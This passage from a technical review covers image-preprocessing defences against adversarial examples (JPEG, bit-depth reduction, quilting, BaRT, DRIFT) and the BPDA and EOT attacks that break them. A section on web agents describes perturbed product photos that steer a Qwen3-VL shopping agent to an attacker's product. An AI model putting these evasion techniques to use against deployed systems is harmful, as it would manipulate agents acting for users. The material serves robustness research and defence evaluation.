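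Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels instead of the usual 256. A change too small to push a value to a different level disappears.

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns instead of pixel values. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, which range from its average brightness to its finest stripes. It then rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of a step size. If the step size is 16, a coefficient of 31 becomes 32. If an attacker raises that coefficient to 36, it still rounds to 32, but raising it to 41 changes the result to 48. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, so more of the fine detail is lost. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the benefit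 of both formats to this loss. Guo and colleagues used a JPEG quality setting of 75 out of 100.

Total variance minimisation discards a random half of the pixel values and looks for the simplest picture z that agrees with the rest:

minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the others, so the first term measures disagreement with the kept values only. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns, and λ sets its weight. A row of pixels with values 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 has a total variation of 0.07. Setting all four to 0.505 reduces this to zero and changes no pixel by more than 0.015. Blurring the edge of an object does not reduce the total variation, because a rise from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1 whether it is sudden or gradual. The method therefore removes faint ripples, which many perturbations resemble,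 and mostly keeps outlines.

Image quilting rebuilds the whole picture using 5 by 5 pixel patches from a database of a million, all taken from clean ImageNet photographs. For each position, it finds the patches closest to the input and uses either the nearest one or one chosen at random from the ten nearest. Where patches overlap, it joins them along the least visible seam. The result contains no pixels from the attacker's image, although the attacker still influences which patches the algorithm chooses.

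The transformations cause different problems for someone who wants to follow a gradient:

| Transformation | Usable derivative? | Random? |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | Yes |
| Bit-depth reduction | No, because of rounding | No |
| JPEG compression | No, because of rounding | No |
| Total variance minimisation | Hard to obtain, because the output is the solution of an optimisation problem | Yes |
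| Image quilting | No, because the choice of patches is discrete | Yes, if it chooses among ten |

### The claims and what the attackers knew

Guo and colleagues used four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the picture towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the network. They measured the size of each change as its L2 length divided by the L2 length of the original picture.

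In the first experiment, the attacker knew the weights of an ordinary ImageNet network but did not know that the defence transformed images before classification. Averaging over crops gave the correct label for 40–60% of the adversarial examples, while total variance minimisation and quilting did so for 30–40%. The network's accuracy on clean images was 76%.

In the second experiment, new networks were trained on transformed pictures and tested on the same adversarial examples, which had been made using the ordinary network. Quilting now withstood 80–90% of the examples from all four attacks. The attacker had no access to the new networks, so this was a transfer attack, and it gave the headline figure of 90% for black-box attacks.

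In a third experiment, the attacker had the weights of the retrained networks but still no access to the transformation. The table shows accuracy at a relative change of 0.06. The last column shows results for ensemble adversarial training, a rival defence that trains a network on one-step adversarial examples made for several networks.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
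|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The comparison favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged, because only the rival defence faced an attacker with full knowledge of it. Quilting also did far worse here than in the transfer test. Much of its 90% must have come from switching to a different network rather than from removing the perturbation. The one-step attack did better against total variance minimisation than any of the stronger attacks. The same happened in the tests of region-based voting, where the stronger attacks fitted their changes too closely to the undefended network.

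Guo and colleagues claimed that their best defence stopped 60% of grey-box attacks. They expected the defences to hold up even if the attacker learned about the transformation. They argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random, and that total variance minimisation and quilting meet both conditions. But they did not test this expectation, and left attacks designed for their defences to future work.

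### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing derivative

To attack f(g(x)) directly, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss L with respect to the original picture. By the chain rule, this is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x)

The second factor is the classifier's input gradient at the transformed picture u, and backpropagation computes it easily. J(x) is the table of derivatives of every output pixel of g with respect to every input pixel. For a transformation that rounds, every entry of J(x) is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too.

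But a defender who wants to keep the classifier accurate has to choose a transformation that changes the picture very little, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x unchanged has a very simple table of derivatives, with 1 for each pixel's effect on itself and 0 elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues substitute this table for J(x), which leaves

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x)

In practice, the attacker transforms the current picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the result and applies that gradient to the untransformed picture.

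A picture of two pixels is enough to show how this works. Let their values be 0.475 and 0.30, and let the defence reduce them to 3 bits, which means rounding to the nearest seventh. The classifier receives 3/7 and 2/7, or 0.429 and 0.286. Suppose it gives the correct label whenever

m = 2u₂ − u₁ − 0.1

is positive. Here m is 0.043, so the label is correct. The true gradient is zero, because raising the first pixel to 0.48 or lowering the second to 0.29 changes nothing after rounding.

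In a grey-box attack, the attacker does not know about the rounding and works with the raw values, for which m is 0.025. The attacker lowers m by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second. One step of 0.01 gives 0.485 and 0.29, and m falls to −0.005. The undefended classifier is now wrong, so the attacker stops. The attack fails because the defended classifier still receives 3/7 and 2/7 and gives the correct label.

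With BPDA, the attacker rounds the picture before evaluating it, finds that the label is still correct, and continues. The gradient of m at the rounded picture is −1 for the first pixel and 2 for the second, so the direction is the same. After the third step the values are 0.505 and 0.27, which round to 4/7 and 2/7, and m is −0.1, so the label is wrong. Each pixel has moved by 0.03, which is within the usual budget of 8/255.

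Rounding turned a change of 0.03 in the first pixel into a change of 0.143 and erased the change in the second. In a large picture with evenly spread values, shifting every value by 0.03 pushes about 21% of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 0.143. The average change is still 0.03, the same as without rounding. The identity function is therefore a reasonable substitute for the rounding function, which is flat almost everywhere but rises at the same average rate over many pixels.

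BPDA also works for a non-differentiable layer inside a network, and for transformations that are not close to the identity. Let q be the layer or transformation, and h any differentiable function with h(z) ≈ q(z). The attacker runs q on the forward pass and uses the derivative of h on the backward pass.

The approximation belongs only on the backward pass. If the attacker also replaces g with the identity on the forward pass, the attack ignores the transformation and becomes the grey-box attack on the bare classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing g on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Keeping g on the forward pass ensures that the attacker evaluates the image the classifier will receive. The approximation makes the gradient slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors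 tend to average out.

### EOT: the gradient of an average

Randomness causes a different problem. If the defence draws a new transformation t for every picture, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. The attacker does not know which transformation the defence will draw, but does know how likely each one is. A sensible goal is therefore to raise the average loss over all possible draws:

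average loss = Σₜ p(t) · L(f(t(x)))

where p(t) is the probability of drawing t. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and p(t) does not depend on the picture. So

∇ₓ Σₜ p(t) · L(f(t(x))) = Σₜ p(t) · ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)))

The gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, so an attacker who cannot compute every term can estimate it by sampling a few transformations at each step and averaging their gradients. Athalye introduced this technique with other colleagues in 2017.

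The gradient from one random crop gives an attacker too little information. A crop of 90 by 90 pixels covers 16% of a 224 by 224 picture. The gradient through that crop is zero for the other 84%, and for the pixels inside, it measures only their effect on the network at that position and magnification. Averaging the gradient over many crops covers the picture and favours changes that work in most of them. The defender averages predictions over 30 crops, which helps the attacker because it makes the defence's output less random.

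If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two techniques by drawing several versions of g(x), computing the classifier's gradient at each one and averaging the gradients.

### The attack on the five transformations

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function as the backward pass against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both together against total variance minimisation and quilting. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and tried to make the classifier assign each one a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing just any mistake. The attack succeeded every time, reducing the accuracy of the strongest defence to 0%.

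Their summary gives the distortion as 0.005, the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is little more than one of the 255 brightness levels. (Another passage gives 0.05, but this looks like a slip, because it also gives 0.01 on Guo and colleagues' relative scale, which corresponds to about 0.005 for a photograph of ordinary brightness.) At this distortion, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, the best transformations had kept more than 60% accuracy against attackers who did not know about them.

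Guo and colleagues were right that fooling a classifier on a whole distribution of transformed pictures is harder than fooling it on one picture. But undefended ImageNet classifiers are so easy to fool that the attacker can still succeed despite the extra difficulty. The defence's designers, however, told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the quilting worked.

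### Why combinations helped little

In the transfer tests by Guo and colleagues, combining transformations raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested defences against an attacker who knows the defence. Their main case was feature squeezing, a detector by Xu, Evans and Qi. It classifies the original picture, a copy with reduced bit depth and a copy smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If the three sets of probabilities differ too much, the detector rejects the picture. Bit-depth reduction should remove small changes to many pixels, and the median filter should remove large changes to a few, so the two ought to complement each other.

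He and colleagues first attacked each part of the detector separately. Rounding has a gradient of zero, so they followed the gradient of the classifier without the rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded picture was misclassified. This resembles BPDA, but takes the gradient at the unrounded picture. They then attacked the full detector by following the gradients for the original and the smoothed copy together. Every attack in the table below succeeded on all the pictures they tried, and the figures are the average L2 changes.

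| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection. Reducing MNIST images to pure black and white made attacks much harder, requiring a change of 3.86, which is not negligible for such small pictures. But MNIST digits are almost black and white to begin with. On CIFAR-10, attacks still succeeded with changes too faint to notice.

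On CIFAR-10, defeating the full detector took a smaller change to the image than defeating bit-depth reduction alone. An image that passes the detector will almost always fool the classifier after bit-depth reduction too, so the combination cannot be weaker. The attack on bit-depth reduction alone had evidently missed smaller changes that would have worked, and the figure of 0.945 therefore overstates the protection from bit-depth reduction.

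He and colleagues also combined three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples and rejected any picture that one of them flagged. This raised the L2 change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18. The increase was probably small because examples designed to get past either of two of the detectors also got past the third more than 90% of the time, though examples designed for the third got past the other two only about 20% of the time.

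These transformations all leave the picture looking much the same and pass it to a classifier with the same weaknesses, so a change that survives one has a good chance of surviving the others. Applying several in a row does not stop BPDA. If each one nearly preserves the picture, the whole chain roughly preserves it too, and the attacker can treat the chain as the identity when computing gradients. If the defender instead averages the predictions from several transformed copies, the attacker can average the gradients over those copies.

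### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues attacked Guo and colleagues' transformations as part of a larger study. It covered all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no formal proof. One of the nine was only a method for detecting adversarial examples. They attacked each defence under the conditions set in its own paper.

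| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005, L2 per pixel | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
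| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005, L2 per pixel | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, L-infinity | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of them completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The last two, both forms of adversarial training, were as robust as claimed, though one of them, cascade adversarial training, had claimed only 16% accuracy under attack.

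Thermometer encoding is similar to bit-depth reduction. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to make the network less linear, and they wrote an attack specifically for this format. Against that attack, the network kept 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

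Their results already showed a sign of masking, because a black-box attack using adversarial examples from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the version with adversarial training, which is worse than adversarial training without any encoding. As with k-WTA, the attack used in training had been too weak.

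Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random, and is more likely to keep those with large outputs. The original evaluation used only one-step attacks. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random prunings at each step reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero.

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how a picture's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed. The distribution is often unusual for adversarial examples, though the measure's inventors had not proposed it as a defence. Attacks that followed the measure's gradient failed, because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the picture moves. The attackers instead made high-confidence examples against the classifier alone, and a detector based on the measure accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of clean pictures.

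The accuracies in the table are not directly comparable because the datasets and budgets differ. Defense-GAN's 55% on MNIST is a weaker result than adversarial training's 47% on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10 is a much harder dataset.

### JPEG and noise in front of web agents

Transformations that need little computation have attracted new interest as a way to protect AI agents that read web pages as pictures. A seller who controls one product photo could alter it so that a shopping agent chooses that product. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) demonstrated this on a mock shop with five products per page. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on a single photo, the attack made an agent using the open model Qwen3-VL choose the target product 93.3% of the time. Without the attack, the agent chose it about a fifth of the time, as expected by chance.

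JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the attack had not been designed to survive compression. Seip and Hein then built a differentiable approximation of JPEG into the attack, which raised its average success rate under real JPEG compression from 22.6% to 41.3% across four models.

Other attacks survive JPEG compression more easily. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), an attack with twice the perturbation budget still succeeded more than 75% of the time after JPEG compression at the same quality, slight blurring or moderate noise. Dziugaite and colleagues had already found that JPEG compression stops only small perturbations.

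In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test of attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. Their agent, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, receives a 960 by 540 pixel page that names a product and shows five numbered photos with prices and ratings, and it has to pick the named product. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. These changes are visible, but two human annotators still recognised the products as well as before.

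For the grey-box attack, Lin and colleagues prepared eight perturbations per page and counted the most damaging one. They used EOT to optimise three of them to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, which a website's ordinary processing might introduce. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

Lin and colleagues compared JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and added Gaussian noise with diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the image and then use a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. Strengthening any of these defences lowers accuracy on clean images. To keep the comparison fair, they measured this loss on 200 clean pages and compared settings with similar losses.

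The adaptive attack starts from the best grey-box perturbation and takes 60 more steps on the same page. It uses BPDA for JPEG and averages over two noise draws per step for the random defences. The accuracies below are for the 60 attacked pages. "DC" is Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier that applies more noise to the regions the model attends to.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Grey-box attack | Adaptive attack |
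|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC purifier, four denoising steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise outside those regions | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With JPEG, the agent chose correctly on 24 of the 60 pages against the grey-box attacker and on 5 (8.3%) against the adaptive one. The 95% interval for the adaptive result runs from 1.7% to 16.7%, so the drop is much too large to be chance. Knowledge of the defence may not explain all of it, because 8.3% is also lower than the undefended agent's accuracy under the grey-box attack, which was at most 28.3%. The extra steps on the page must have made the attack stronger in general. An adaptive attack on the undefended agent would have separated the two effects, but Lin and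 colleagues do not report one.

The grey-box results were similar on a second model and on 273 new pages, where JPEG kept 44.0% and the DC purifier 83.2%. Bit-depth reduction to 3 bits kept 36.7% on the original pages and 39.2% on the new ones, but was not tested against the adaptive attack. Stronger compression helps up to a point. At quality 10, JPEG kept 68.3% against the grey-box attacker but lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy.

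The purifier's advantage requires extra computing time. One pass of the four-step DC purifier took about a second per page on a data-centre graphics card, and the agent combined four passes for each decision. The original 200-step version took 46 seconds per pass and was no more robust.

The purifiers' accuracy under adaptive attack is also less certain than JPEG's. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 of the pages, the single-level purifier's accuracy fell by another 15 points, so the shorter attack had overstated its robustness. They also varied the attacker's budget on 10 pages. The DC purifier's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 70% at 16/255 and 75% at 24/255, and fell to 30% only at 128/255. When a larger budget doesn't make an attack more successful, that is one of the warning signs of gradient masking, although ten pages are too few to confirm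 it here. Lin and colleagues describe the purifiers' results under adaptive attack as upper bounds.

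## Random transformations drawn afresh for each image

JPEG compression changes a given picture in the same way every time, so an attacker who knows the settings can test a perturbation against the exact transformation the defender will use. If the defender picks a new transformation at random for every picture, the attacker has to compute the perturbation without knowing which transformation the picture will go through. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) argued in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* that such a defence could therefore stop even white-box iterative attacks.

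That much is true. But, as with Guo and colleagues' random crops, the attacker only needs a perturbation that works for most draws.

### Resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues worked with ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Their defence resizes each picture to a random width and height r between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. A picture of size r fits on the square in (331 − r + 1)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

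33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

The classifier does not need to be retrained. On 5,000 images that four ImageNet networks had all classified correctly, the networks still got 97.3% to 99.3% right with the defence in place.

Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once "computationally impossible" and tested three weaker attackers. One did not know about the defence. Another computed the perturbation for a single pattern, with the picture in the centre, and the last used 21 fixed patterns together. These are the accuracies for one of the networks, Inception-v3:

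| Attack | Defence unknown | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, budget 2/255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

As in the tests of region-based voting, the one-step attack did better than both iterative attacks in every column, because the iterative attacks had overfitted their perturbations to the patterns they were given. The Carlini and Wagner attack left the network with 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns it was fitted to and 62.9% on freshly drawn ones.

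Another experiment by Xie and colleagues casts doubt on the role of randomness. They replaced the random resizing with a fixed enlargement from 330 to 331 pixels. Accuracy against the Carlini and Wagner attack was 97.8%, about the same as with thousands of random patterns. An attacker could have predicted this enlargement, so the defence worked by disrupting perturbations that had been computed without it.

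The defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone.

### Sampling instead of enumerating

Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging the gradient over random draws (EOT), with new draws at every step. An attack on only the 21 fixed patterns could fit those patterns without generalising to the other 12,507, and using new draws prevents this overfitting. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, and the classifier gave every image the wrong label they had chosen for it. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

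The number of possible patterns hardly matters to an attack that averages over random draws, because the error in the average depends on how many draws the attacker takes and how much they differ. Here the draws differ little, since each is almost the same picture, slightly shifted and enlarged.

In fact they differ so little that an attacker doesn't need to average over several draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran the attack with one draw per step, and 200 steps were enough for 100% success at causing any wrong label. The original attack had used 30 draws at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradients per image. Against Guo and colleagues' input transformations, 1,000 gradients gave 99.0% success. An iterative attack uses a new draw at each step, so it averages over the draws as it goes.

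### The Barrage of Random Transforms

This suggests making the draws more different from one another. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) collected 25 transforms, including JPEG compression, swirls, added noise, colour shifts and cropping. For each image, the defence (BaRT) picks up to ten of them and applies them in random order with random settings. Ten transforms have 3,628,800 possible orders, not counting the settings.

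The BaRT team deliberately chose weak transforms. According to NVIDIA's article *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, they could defeat each one on its own with complete reliability. The defence relied on the assumption that no single perturbation would survive all the combinations. An undefended ImageNet network had 76% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. A network trained for the defence had 65% accuracy on clean images with either five or ten transforms per image. Its accuracy under attack was 16% with five transforms and 36% with ten. Targeted attacks against ten transforms never succeeded.

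Raff and colleagues described this as a 24-fold improvement on earlier work. The multiple is so large because the baseline, an adversarially trained network, kept only 1.5% accuracy under attack.

The team tried to attack their own defence properly. At each step they averaged the gradients from 40 random draws, and they trained a small network to imitate each transform in the backward pass (a form of BPDA). Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. The article presents this as a strength because, as in cryptography, the aim is to make an attack require too much computation to try. Mahmood and colleagues later ran the black-box tests that the article lacked.

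### How many draws an attacker needs

The designers also compared the gradients at successive steps of their attack. The average cosine similarity was 0.374 in absolute value with one transform per image and 0.016 with ten, so with ten transforms successive gradients were almost at right angles. They took this as evidence that no perturbation could work against so many combinations of transforms. But the similarity would also be close to zero if the gradients shared a useful direction hidden by noise.

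Suppose each draw gives the true average gradient g plus a random error whose squared length is s² on average. Averaging n independent draws leaves g alone and reduces the squared error to s²/n. The expected similarity between two such averages is then roughly

‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + s²/n)

Putting in 0.016 and n = 40 gives s² ≈ 2,460 · ‖g‖². The error in a single draw is about 50 times as long as the gradient it obscures. (This assumes that the true gradient barely changes from one step to the next. If it does change, the noise is smaller.) The similarity between the attacker's estimate and the true gradient is 1/√(1 + s²/(n‖g‖²)), which works out as follows:

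| Draws per step | Similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.13 |
| 2,460 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 |

Forty draws were therefore far too few to estimate the gradient accurately, although the estimate still pointed somewhat in the right direction. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

An attacker need not buy all that accuracy at every step, however. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems: after T steps with gradient noise σ, the remaining error is of the order of 1/T + σ/√T. With n draws per step, σ becomes σ/√n and the bound becomes

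1/T + σ/√(nT)

The noise term depends only on nT, the total number of gradients. An attacker can shrink it equally by using more draws per step or more steps, but more steps also shrink the other term. Neural networks are not convex, but Sitawarin and colleagues saw much the same pattern. In one version of their attack, going from 5 draws to 20 at each of 200 steps lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 59.6%. Going from 200 steps to 800 with 10 draws each, also a fourfold increase in gradients, lowered it from 63.8% to 51.7%.

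### The white-box re-evaluation

Raff's team could not release its code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with the designers' help. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The rebuilt defence had 88.1% accuracy on clean images. When they attacked it using the imitation networks for the backward pass, as the designers had, accuracy fell to 52.3%. Treating every transform as the identity was cruder but lowered accuracy further, to 36.5%. Because 21 of the 26 transforms in the rebuilt pool were differentiable, they could also use exact gradients for those and the imitation networks for the other five, which lowered accuracy to 25.2%.

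The original test was flawed more because the attacker's substitutes for derivatives were poor than because some transforms had no derivative. In a network built to imitate a transform, each output pixel depends only on input pixels up to about 11 positions away. The network therefore cannot imitate a crop that moves pixels much further across an image 224 pixels wide. In a chain of ten transforms, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

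Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind that they could, using only differentiable transforms or smooth versions of them. They drew on a pool of 33 and tuned the settings automatically to maximise robustness. Their attack on it is mostly a collection of ways to get more out of noisy gradients:

- It averages the logits over the draws and then takes the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one. This gave less noisy gradients than ordinary EOT, which averages the losses.
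- It applies the transforms in the same order in all the draws of one step. This biases the gradient but makes it less noisy, and on its own took the accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.
- It halves the part of the gradient that passes through the network's residual blocks, relying more on the connections that skip them. The trick comes from transfer attacks, and each new draw is in effect a slightly different model to transfer to.
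- It adds momentum, so that each step also uses the gradients of earlier steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

Momentum helped the attack most on Imagenette, where accuracy stayed at 51% without it. AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops at the first wrong label, which against a random defence may be due to chance in the transformation drawn. Its mode for randomised defences did even worse, leaving accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack.

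The CIFAR-10 result is less damning, because an undefended network drops to 0% under attack and the random defence keeps 29.9%, a substantial gain unless a better attack turns up. But an adversarially trained network with no randomness had about the same clean accuracy (81.9%) and kept 45.3% under attack. Adding adversarial training to the random defence brought it to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.7% on Imagenette. As with k-WTA, the attack used in training was too weak. It ran for 50 steps, but the defence's randomness means a good attack needs more than a thousand.

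### DRIFT: filters with diverging gradients

Averaging works because the gradients from different draws have something in common. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, call this "gradient consensus" and set out to train it away. DRIFT puts four small filters in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier and sends each picture through one of them, picked at random. A filter adds a learned correction to the picture:

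f(x) = x + Conv(ReLU(Conv(x)))

where each Conv is a layer of 3 by 3 pixel filters. For two filters with input gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, the consensus is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

Γ = ( gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) )²

Training has four objectives. The first two are to classify clean images and adversarial examples made for the bare classifier correctly through every filter. The other two penalise squared cosines, one between the filters' own responses to small changes in the image and the other between the whole system's responses. Both penalties use random probe directions because the full Jacobian matrices would be too large to compute.

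Guesmi and Shafique retested older defences along with their own, DRIFT, on four ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 40 attack steps. Under BPDA and EOT together, accuracy with JPEG compression fell to 0% on all four. BaRT with five transforms kept between 5.2% and 11.2% accuracy against projected gradient descent and between 0% and 9.4% against AutoAttack. DRIFT kept 60.19% accuracy on ResNet-v2, compared with 84.66% on clean images.

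The 60.19% figure overstates DRIFT's robustness. DRIFT's filters have usable derivatives, so replacing those derivatives with BPDA's approximation only weakens the attack. Guesmi and Shafique measured 53.78% with the true gradients and EOT, and 50.12% with AutoAttack.

These tests also used only five draws per step. *DRIFT* reports what happens with more draws on another classifier, ViT-B/16:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
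|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 4/255, accuracy was still falling as the number of draws rose from 10 to 20, so even 38.57% is probably too high. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that 10 to 30 draws are usual and argues that a fair test needs enough of them to approximate the defence's average output closely.

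With four filters, the attacker has no reason to draw at random. Computing the gradient through each filter once gives the exact average in four passes, while five random draws take one more pass and miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

Even perfect divergence would not stop such an attacker. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are orthogonal, so that the consensus is zero. Their average then has a cosine of 1/√4, or 0.5, with each of them, so a step in that direction raises the loss through every filter, half as fast as a step made for that filter alone. The gradients would cancel out only if they pointed in opposite directions, and the training penalises that too, because a squared cosine is as high for opposite directions as for identical ones. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem does not cover this case, because it is about a perturbation made for a single filter and transferred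 to the others.

Their training makes the attacks they tried much harder. Under the same adaptive attack on ResNet-v2, filters trained without the two divergence terms kept 3.70%, while the full version kept 53.78%. They also checked that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded and matched small measured changes in the loss. Those checks rule out a broken gradient, but not an attack that stopped too early or averaged over too few random draws.

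No one outside the team behind DRIFT appears to have published an attack on it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that the usual versions of projected gradient descent are weak against similar designs, which choose among several models at random, but that an attack designed for them succeeds. An obvious next test would be to attack DRIFT with all four exact gradients, momentum and a thousand steps.

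### What randomness costs each side

Random transformations increase the computation an attack needs. Ten steps of projected gradient descent are usually enough against an ordinary network, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps with 10 draws each against random transformations, or about a thousand times as many gradients. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The defender also needs more computation for every image, attacked or not. Sitawarin and colleagues' defence classifies 20 transformed copies of each image.

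The other cost is clean accuracy, as in BaRT's drop from 76% to 65%. Gao and colleagues argue that this loss and the apparent robustness are closely linked. Their example has a single number as input. It is normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by its sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give these values:

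| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defence first adds the noise. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restore the clean accuracy, and the gain in robustness disappears. That gain didn't amount to much in this example, because the noise also lowers accuracy under attack, though by less than it lowers clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues also saw robustness fall in real networks after fine-tuning on transformed images.

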